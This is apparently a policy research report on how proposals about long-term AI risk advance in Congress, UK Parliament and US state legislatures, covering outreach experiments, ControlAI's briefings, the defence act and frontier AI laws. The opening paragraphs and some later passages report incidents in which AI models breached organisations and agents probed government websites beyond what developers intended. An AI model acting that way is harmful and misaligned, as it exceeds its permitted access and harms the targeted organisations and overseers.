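On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

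The first reactions in Washington took weeks. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in the second week of September, about eight weeks after the attack. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and on 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on a response. But an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

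Nearly five months after the attack, the incidents had brought attention and some endorsement, but no federal statute. The delay fits Birkland's finding that a focusing event works best when its causes and harms are clear. Anyone can see a plane crash, but the public learned who had attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI investigated and published the result. AI companies can therefore influence whether an incident becomes a focusing event. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that influence and probably bring more such events to politicians' attention.

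Some of the official activity that autumn was not a response to the attack. In late September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

### Which proposals were already written

Several of the ideas now before Congress existed before July, so they cannot have originated with the attack, although it may have sped them up. The bipartisan Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers was already before Congress in April. WPXI lists transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals in December, but the two state laws and the abandoned federal reporting rule show that both ideas are older than the attack.

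The attack is more likely to have affected what legislators added to these ideas afterwards. In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI that she had written with a Republican colleague. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The duties for recursive self-improvement are fully a long-term proposal, and the attack may have helped them even though it didn't involve recursive self-improvement. But Trahan was also writing after an election that had given her party control of both chambers, so the attack can't fully explain the additions.

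Another event that autumn shows how much faster Congress can move when legislation is already drafted. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. Before the end of November, legislators from both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' leaders in the House.

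They drew the wording from several existing bills. Lau and colleagues write that Huang's reinstatement added momentum to this push, not that the scandal caused it. The chip limits had not become law by the start of December either, but they had taken about a month to reach revised text for a particular bill. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, legislators were still debating which safeguards to choose.

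### What the midterms measured

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seemed to show that voters wanted action on AI, but news reports disagree about what subject an NBC exit poll covered. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give it as data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives it as "AI and data centers". In the poll, 56 percent of voters called the subject either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a "major" factor (33 percent).

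Either way, 56 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could give many subjects the same rating. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes a poll that found strong opposition to data centres among Wisconsin voters, who still ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The same article quotes an investment analyst who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but these figures make that hard to believe.

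Local votes show more clearly what people objected to. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The measures dealt with electricity demand, site size, farmland use and residents' say in approvals. Many set a limit of 25 megawatts, and some applied for only 180 days. Capping a data centre's electricity use protects a town's power supply but does not regulate what the computers inside may do.

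Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults that asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 percent, followed by noise and other effects on daily life at 15 percent. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Distrust of AI is the closest of these to concern about long-term risk, but it could just as well mean distrust of chatbots or of the companies' owners.

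The two kinds of concern overlap. Voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose a data centre in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). There is also better evidence of worry about AI itself. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the WPXI report describes a public that overwhelmingly wants government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Those answers are closer to long-term risk than anything in the exit poll, but agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and politicians cannot tell from the answers how many votes depend on the issue.

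AI can therefore have high salience, meaning it matters a lot to voters, even if they aren't concerned about long-term risk. A newly elected member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a law on electricity prices, without mentioning superintelligence. That would also fit Schiff's finding that Congress followed the public mainly on the economic side of AI, if the pattern from 2017 to 2019 still holds. Long-term proposals must also compete for the new majority's time. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into chip exports, surveillance, Elon Musk's satellite company Starlink, and platforms' role in elections, among many other things.

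### The case for preparing before a crisis

Since attention comes and goes, Whittlestone advises advocates to write detailed plans for rules that have no chance today, so that the plans are ready when interest returns. The blogger gabsherm supports this advice with three historical examples in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. In 2008 Congress passed a bank rescue within days, based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the attacks of September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had made nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered in 2020.

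These cases only partly support the idea, because all of them are crises that led to a law, and nobody lists the prepared plans that went unused through repeated crises. The cyberattack law came about two years after the hack, so other causes could easily have contributed. gabsherm also points out that in every case the winning text came through relationships inside government. An outside group with an equally good draft may never be asked for it, so gabsherm advises advocates to get to know legislative staff years in advance.

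A crisis may narrow even a well-prepared proposal, because legislators tend to write rules for the accident they have just seen. Some of the ideas in Congress in December 2026 fit the July attack closely, such as incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently goes far beyond that attack.

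Crisis measures may also fail to last. ChatGPT opened a policy window that led to Biden's executive order on AI, but his successor revoked it. Leicht warns that early rules for technology that does not exist yet invite broad opposition because their costs come before their benefits. He would have used the first window to build and fund testing institutes, which meet less resistance and can give credible advice when the next window opens. A crisis can produce broad, lasting law, as the PATRIOT Act shows. But that act gave powers to agencies that wanted them, whereas most AI safety rules put duties on companies that may not want them.

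Events since 2024 support part of Leicht's argument. The British institute he praised outlasted a change of government. The American one, which he thought vulnerable because of its link to Biden's order, survived with a narrower mission. But he also expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective the next time, and California still passed a frontier AI law, though it mainly requires transparency.

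He admits that his advice to wait until risks are more tangible depends on danger growing fairly smoothly, so that smaller accidents come before large ones. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of that kind. If the next serious incident is a catastrophe, advocates who waited will have lost the years in which a government could have hired and trained people to deal with it.

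## What persuades individual legislators to engage?

A plan written before a crisis helps only if some legislator has already made time to hear about it. American political scientists have studied what persuades legislators to make that time by randomly assigning them different messages and comparing the responses. In the UK, ControlAI has briefed legislators one at a time, warning them about superintelligence, and recorded who went on to sign its statement on the subject. None of the American experiments tested such a warning, but they have much better controls, since ControlAI had no comparison group.

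### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Their experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested whether stories attract policymakers as well as expert information does on a subject as technical as AI. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

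Some emails contained a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, as a control, only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one framed around economic and international competition and the other around ethics, for six emails in all. According to Schiff and Schiff, the stories included growing competition between the US and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

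Compared with the control, expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Framing AI policy around ethics worked as well as framing it around competition, among both Democrats and Republicans.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. Two other mailings to state legislators had very different response rates. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes a Cornell experiment that sent more than 32,000 messages, written in the style of constituent letters, to about 7,000 state legislators. Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the messages written by people and 15.4 percent of those written by the language model GPT-3. Only about 2 percent of legislators responded to a survey invitation that Schiff and Schiff helped to send in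 December 2021.

If 5 percent of offices engaged with the control email, a 34 percent increase would bring that to 6.7 percent, or about 41 more offices in a group of 2,400. Expert information would have brought it to 6.4 percent, about seven fewer offices than the stories did, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. With a base rate this low, the experiment would support the claim that adding substance to an email helps. It would be too small to show that stories and facts work equally well, because a modest advantage for either could have gone unnoticed.

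Offices also engaged much more if they were in a better-resourced legislature or in a state that had not yet passed any AI law. Some American legislatures have full-time staff, while others meet for about a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma for advocates, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach. This pattern suggests that staff and time help make a legislature receptive to long-term proposals. California and New York, which passed the frontier AI laws, have two of the best-resourced legislatures in the country.

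The experiment is much weaker evidence about long-term risk, because it took place a year before ChatGPT was released and its stories were about a current harm and a current rivalry. Clicking on a link also involves no commitment. An aide who opened a fact sheet about facial recognition may have had no interest in superintelligence, and may have opened it to argue against regulation.

A message that gets legislators' attention can also reduce their support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Childcare is a more familiar subject than AI, so legislators may have had firmer opinions that conflicted with the stories. Even so, an advocate who chooses a message by its click rate could lose votes.

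### From attention to support

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) came closer to measuring votes. In this experiment, a staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus gave legislators one-to-one briefings on bills about veterans. Zelizer chose the bills for each briefing at random, so he could compare legislators' positions on bills they were briefed on with their positions on the rest. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it. At that rate, a legislator who would otherwise have cosponsored 10 out of 100 bills would cosponsor 16.

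Most of the briefings were favourable, but one described a flaw in a bill's drafting. Legislators who heard about the flaw became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This suggests that the content of the briefings influenced legislators, and makes it less likely that the other results only reflect politeness to a visiting colleague.

However, the briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill and had little effect on those who weren't, so positions became more polarised. Information also had its largest effect when the source and the legislator were alike. An outside AI safety group with a proposal that many members dislike should expect less than 60 percent, because it lacks the caucus staffer's standing and its cause is less popular than veterans' issues.

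Another experiment gives more hope of changing minds across party lines. Political Science Now's *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?* describes how the researcher Lee asked policymakers about needle exchanges, the safety of genetically modified organisms, and rent control. A randomly chosen group first read a summary of expert opinion. This group moved towards the experts' position, even when it contradicted their party's usual view.

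The two results may differ because Lee asked for an opinion, while Zelizer recorded who put their name to a bill. A politician can agree with experts in a survey without political consequences. Experts also have no settled view on AI risk of the kind Lee could summarise. Many leading researchers have called extinction from AI a serious danger and others have dismissed the idea, so a legislator can find a distinguished scientist on either side.

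Legislators also learn from one another. In three experiments for his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) found that cues from close colleagues determined a much larger share of legislators' positions than earlier studies had suggested. A briefing and a colleague's cue together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. When legislators discussed bills in groups, the coalitions behind those bills became less divided by party. An advocate who briefs some legislators may therefore also influence colleagues who did not attend.

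### How AI became a party matter

The email experiment found no difference between the parties, but the follow-up survey found one. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to handle, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. But the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could miss large disagreements. For answers near 50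 percent, the parties would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The differences that did appear are therefore likely to be large. Two thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. This counts against Leicht and others' argument that a public testing institute is the long-term proposal least likely to meet resistance. Companies may not mind such an institute, but a Republican legislator may see it as an expansion of government.

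Jacobson and colleagues traced how legislators argued over AI in three states between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's bill concerned software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first warned of racial bias, and opponents replied that the bias was only theoretical. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. After an amendment removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

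In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against a proposal for some of those employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, although it contained no penalties.

In 2021, Colorado passed a bill against discrimination in insurers' use of AI on a straight party-line vote. Industry groups testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, with no academics present. The next year, six academics testified for a bill limiting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes even though it was fairly strict. The academics may have helped, but the insurance bill also faced ten insurance associations, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill.

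In the cases Jacobson and colleagues studied, legislators agreed when AI looked like a new problem and divided when it became part of an existing dispute. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing which existing policy area to attach a new issue to, as when an advocate presents an AI bill as a matter of transparency instead of racial justice. The study covered only four cases, all laws that passed, and none concerned frontier AI. Still, the pattern suggests that proposals on long-term risk have an advantage, since neither American party had a settled position on superintelligence.

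That advantage may already be shrinking. Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan opportunities have narrowed since 2022, and that early agreement on mild rules may have hidden disagreement about stronger ones. By March 2026, Democratic state legislators were sharing and adapting bill language in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). If colleagues' cues matter as much as Zelizer found, such a group could spread a bill to many states quickly. It could also lead Republicans to see frontier AI bills as Democratic.

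### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI has gone further than any of these researchers in asking legislators directly about superintelligence. Its staff approach British parliamentarians without an introduction, brief them in person, and ask them to sign a four-sentence public statement. The statement cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI systems boost growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent ones would compromise national and global security. It then asks the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

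*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48.5 percent signed afterwards.

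The analysis counts from December 2024, which gives 16 months and about 94 signatures a year (125 / 16 × 12). About three staff members worked on the UK parliament campaign, so each accounts for about 31 signatures a year. But García Martínez, who leads the briefings, dates the first ones to September 2024 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Counting from then, the campaign took 20 months, and the rates fall to 75 signatures a year and 25 per staff member.

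The 48.5 percent figure covers only people who had agreed to a meeting. Legislators who consider the whole subject absurd can ignore the invitation, which leaves them out of the calculation. The figure can help a campaign decide whether another meeting is worth an hour, but it doesn't measure the share of all legislators who could be persuaded.

Meetings also can't account for all of the signatures. Even if each of the 160 or so meetings had been with a different politician who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5 percent would have produced about 78 signatures. So around 47 people must have signed in some other way, such as by email or before their meeting began. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but the campaign attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails.

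Colleagues probably explain some of the rest. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to be first. Signatures then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. This resembles the cue-taking that Zelizer measured, although the only evidence here is her own recollection of a campaign she ran.

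She also found that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went. A background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology seemed to matter more. American state legislators gave similar answers across parties in 2021, when the subject was new to them, so her experience may have more to do with the issue being new than with anything specific to Britain.

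ControlAI describes its work as a funnel from outreach to briefings, signatures, public statements and finally parliamentary action, and the numbers fall quickly along the way.

| Step | Count by 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 160 |
| Signatures | 125 |
| Public statements by parliamentarians on extinction risk | 20 |
| Debates in the House of Lords | 2 |
| Amendments to a government bill | 1, with 11 co-sponsors |
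| Laws | 0 |

One of the two debates in January 2026 was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The amendment, which a ControlAI supporter drafted with the group's input, would let a minister order data centres or AI models shut down in an emergency. Within a year and a half, ControlAI had won attention in Parliament and a good deal of endorsement. But about 47 MPs is only 7 percent of the House of Commons, and ministers have most of the influence over a British bill.

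lgonza and the co-author admit that they cannot be sure whether these parliamentarians would have spoken up without ControlAI, since AI was in the news throughout. They argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because only British legislators had acknowledged the risk of extinction so openly. García Martínez herself mentions other causes, including sexualised deepfakes, which led some members to ask whether existing law was adequate. The comparison with other countries is also out of date, now that Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban superintelligence in the US Congress. ControlAI has briefed American offices too, however, so his bill does not show whether legislators would speak up without its briefings.

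### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They are not neutral, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and counts some ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI also supplied much of their data on the campaign and had a chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all this and conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI.

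They rank ControlAI at or near the top for speed, counting MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures together. Their figures also allow a comparison of MPs alone, who are in one respect the hardest to recruit because they have to face voters.

| Campaign | What a supporter did | Supporters counted | Period | All supporters a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | About 47 MPs, 46 peers, 32 devolved members | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
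| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, and at well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Its overall lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and devolved members. However, Zero Hour's figure is an average over more than five years, and campaigns often slow down once they have signed up their natural allies. It would be better to compare the first 16 months of each campaign.

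The claim about efficiency also depends on a staffing estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two. The paper estimates that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. If it had two, it recruited about 22 parliamentarians per person each year, fewer than ControlAI's 31. If it had one, it recruited 45.

The other five campaigns are harder to compare because their supporters did such different things, and there is no standard way to weigh a voter's promise on a doorstep against an MP's signature on a statement about extinction. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to endorse broad principles and reached more than 130 of them in 15 years. Results UK, an international development charity, counts more than 375 members of parliamentary groups after 40 years. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, made up of Conservative MPs, organised open letters against climate policy that about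 50 people signed. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected online pledges from 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters.

lgonza and the co-author try to correct for this by rating how much each campaign asked. They rate ControlAI's request "high" and that of the People's Pledge only "moderate", even though 81 Conservative MPs had to defy their party to vote for a referendum in October 2011. ControlAI's statement ends by asking for regulation that the government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign it without rebelling. Someone with no ties to the campaign might have reversed those two ratings.

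Other features of the comparison support the authors' conclusion. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so a new group that keeps up with any of them has done well. ControlAI also began with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. Before its campaign, the authors could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the US congressman Ted Lieu. Zero Hour, by contrast, began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency.

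The number of signatures is a poor guide to what happens next. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected names on an early day motion, which commits an MP to almost nothing. Yet a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign's launch and became law in 2008. The campaign had persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and won the backing of more than 100 organisations. The People's Pledge, which contributed to the later referendum, also drew on strong public feeling. ControlAI had a UK mailing list of about 50,000 by May 2026, so its support in Parliament had outpaced its public support.

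A campaign can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which gives it some protection when one party loses seats to another, but it has not yet been through a general election.

### Extinction or present harms?

Advocates disagree about whether to tell legislators plainly that AI could cause human extinction or to begin with harms they can already see. ControlAI takes the first approach. When it showed its draft statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes that she sometimes believed them. But by February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

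ControlAI gave everyone the same statement, so there is no way to tell whether the word "extinction" helped. A milder statement might have attracted 80 signatures or 250. The wording also lets a cautious politician keep some distance, because it reports that scientists and company heads are worried about extinction and then asks for regulation. In Lee's experiment, policymakers moved towards expert opinion even when it went against their party's usual view, which suggests why this approach might work. The endorsement by Nobel Prize winners may have persuaded people more than the description of the danger did.

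García Martínez argues for plain speaking partly on grounds of honesty. An advocate who tells each audience what it wants to hear will eventually be caught and lose the trust of people whose help matters. Plain speaking is also practical, because legislators who join a campaign out of dislike for deepfakes may leave when it asks them to prohibit superintelligence, while those who signed a statement about extinction at least know the subject. ControlAI started with signatures of this kind and made the case for a prohibition once members understood the problem.

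The nonprofit CivAI demonstrates AI's dangers to officials. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists federal standards officials, Washington-area police and a multistate group of legislators studying AI regulation among CivAI's audiences. Legislators who see a demonstration don't have to imagine a technology that does not exist. The list is evidence that CivAI has access to officials, but not that any of them changed position afterwards.

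The email experiment provides better evidence for starting with present harms. Emails about social and ethical harms, including the story of Williams's arrest, drew as much engagement as those about international competition. Leicht's complaint that early warnings about AI-designed pathogens damaged advocates' credibility also supports this approach. So does García Martínez's experience with a parliamentarian who asked, halfway through a briefing, what he or she could actually do about the problem. A member who hears about poor bus services, by contrast, knows whom to call. After that meeting, García Martínez began to bring up practical next steps much earlier.

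The American state cases complicate the choice between warning legislators about present harms and warning them about extinction, because parties already argue about present harms. In Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, talk of racial bias hardened opposition, while complaints about opaque software brought the parties together. Parties have no such history of arguing about extinction, so a warning about it may divide legislators less than a warning about biased hiring would, even though it sounds far more extreme. That could explain ControlAI's support across parties, but so could several other factors.

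The two approaches may also lead to different laws. A legislator who responds to a demonstration of deepfakes can address the concern with a rule about deepfakes and never consider more capable systems. But García Martínez has seen deepfakes prompt some members to look further into AI. An incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face might suit both approaches, since it caused real harm and also showed AI agents doing something their developer had not intended.

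A campaign could settle part of the dispute by giving half of the legislators it meets a statement about extinction and the other half one about present harms, both ending with the same request. One country would probably be too small for this test, judging by ControlAI's numbers. By February 2026, García Martínez had given introductory briefings to 126 parliamentarians in person. If 63 of them had seen each statement, the shares who signed would have had to differ by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Campaigns in several countries would have to pool their results and follow the same legislators long enough to see how they vote.

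## How do proposals become law in parliaments and state legislatures?

A legislator who takes long-term AI risk seriously still needs a bill that can reach a vote. American advocates have tried adding a clause to a large bill that Congress must pass, passing a state law, and introducing a separate national bill. State bills seem to pass more often than federal ones. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 12 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent of federal AI bills since 2015. The two figures may rest on different definitions of an AI bill, and very few of the 131 laws dealt with frontier AI. But the gap is wide enough that an advocate with no strong preference should probably try a state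 first.

### Clauses in the annual defence act

A must-pass bill is one that a legislature passes every year or cannot reject without serious consequences. The best American example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

The Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate each write a version of the defence bill. Members can ask their committee to include a clause in the first draft, or propose it later as an amendment, in committee or on the floor. The leaders of the two committees then negotiate a single text. They can drop a clause without a public vote, and if it falls under another committee's subject, they normally want that committee's leaders to agree to it. Each chamber then votes on the whole text, so an opponent of one clause would have to vote against the entire bill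 to stop it.

Most of the AI legislation Congress has enacted since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of larger bills, because party leaders rarely give separate bills time on the floor. In August 2026, Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by a law and lobbying firm, listed only one AI bill that the current Congress had passed, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. The summary left out the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025 and contains many AI clauses. Among other things, the act bars the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from Defense Department systems, requires security rules for military AI and a common method of assessing models, and restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI and other advanced technologies.

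Most of those clauses deal with present technology or present rivals. Section 1535, however, requires the department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 and to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any now in use, including artificial general intelligence. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must study where the technology is heading, what rival countries are doing and how people can remain able to override such systems. The department must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This long-term proposal became law while every federal bill to regulate frontier developers was still pending.

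It is unconfirmed whether the department met the April deadline, so the provision counts as adopted but not implemented. The report due in January will be an early sign of implementation that outsiders can check. The department could have created such a committee without a law, so Congress added at most a deadline, two senior officials accountable for the work, and a duty to report. The committee expires at the end of 2027, a year before the next presidential inauguration, so its ability to survive a change of president will go untested unless Congress renews it.

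Proposals about the military, foreign rivals or government purchasing are the best fit for the annual defence act. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on AI in lethal strikes and domestic surveillance. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) presents the bill as coming ahead of that year's defence act. The chip limits that members hope to attach to the act for fiscal 2027 are also a good fit. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bills these limits come from would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely.

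A licence for private AI developers, a liability rule or a ban on superintelligence is hard to attach to a must-pass defence bill, because such proposals belong to committees other than Armed Services and have enough opponents to put the whole bill at risk. Attempts at pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, have already run into this problem. In 2025 a ten-year ban on state AI rules was included in a budget bill, which could pass the Senate by a simple majority but was limited by the Byrd rule to matters of spending and revenue. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Commerce Committee therefore redrafted the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate still removed it. Republican leaders then tried to add pre-emption to the fiscal 2026 defence act and gave up when members of both parties objected. Clauses pass more easily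 in must-pass bills when few people oppose them, which is one reason so many of the AI provisions in these bills create committees and order reports.

### What California removed from SB 1047

States have gone further than Congress in regulating private developers, but only after cutting back their first drafts. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks, build in safeguards, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by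 how risky their use was.

The next year the same state senator, Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, after a group of experts convened by Newsom had reported. The new bill dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases and the board. It kept whistleblower protections, a plan for public computing facilities and the idea of a written safety plan, which large developers must now publish and follow. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

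SB 53 requires a company to write down how it will handle catastrophic risk and to follow that plan, but sets no minimum safety standard for the plan. The law's value depends heavily on how officials enforce it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that the choices California makes now will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

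The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to a rewrite that removed the prohibition and largely followed SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and a new state office to receive the reports. In both states, the legislature passed a strict bill and the governor insisted on a milder one.

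Illinois has since adopted one of the duties that California removed. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements. Tam also reports that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that a narrower law in Connecticut covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans. If later states keep adding duties beyond these plans, the weak version that passed in California may prove to be a first step, but one audit requirement that has not yet started is little evidence of that.

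Utah offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53 in several respects. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, put the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It also required a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

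The letter may not have been the only cause, since Utah's legislature meets for just 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. But Republican legislators in Utah probably didn't dislike the idea, since no one on the committee voted no. Voters did not punish Fiefia for the bill either. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

A state can undo an AI law within two years of passing it, even without a change of governor. In 2024, Colorado enacted a broad AI Act aimed at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complains that the new version drops many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband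 Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The original law dealt with present harms, so it may have had more opponents than a frontier law that covers only a few companies.

### Four federal proposals

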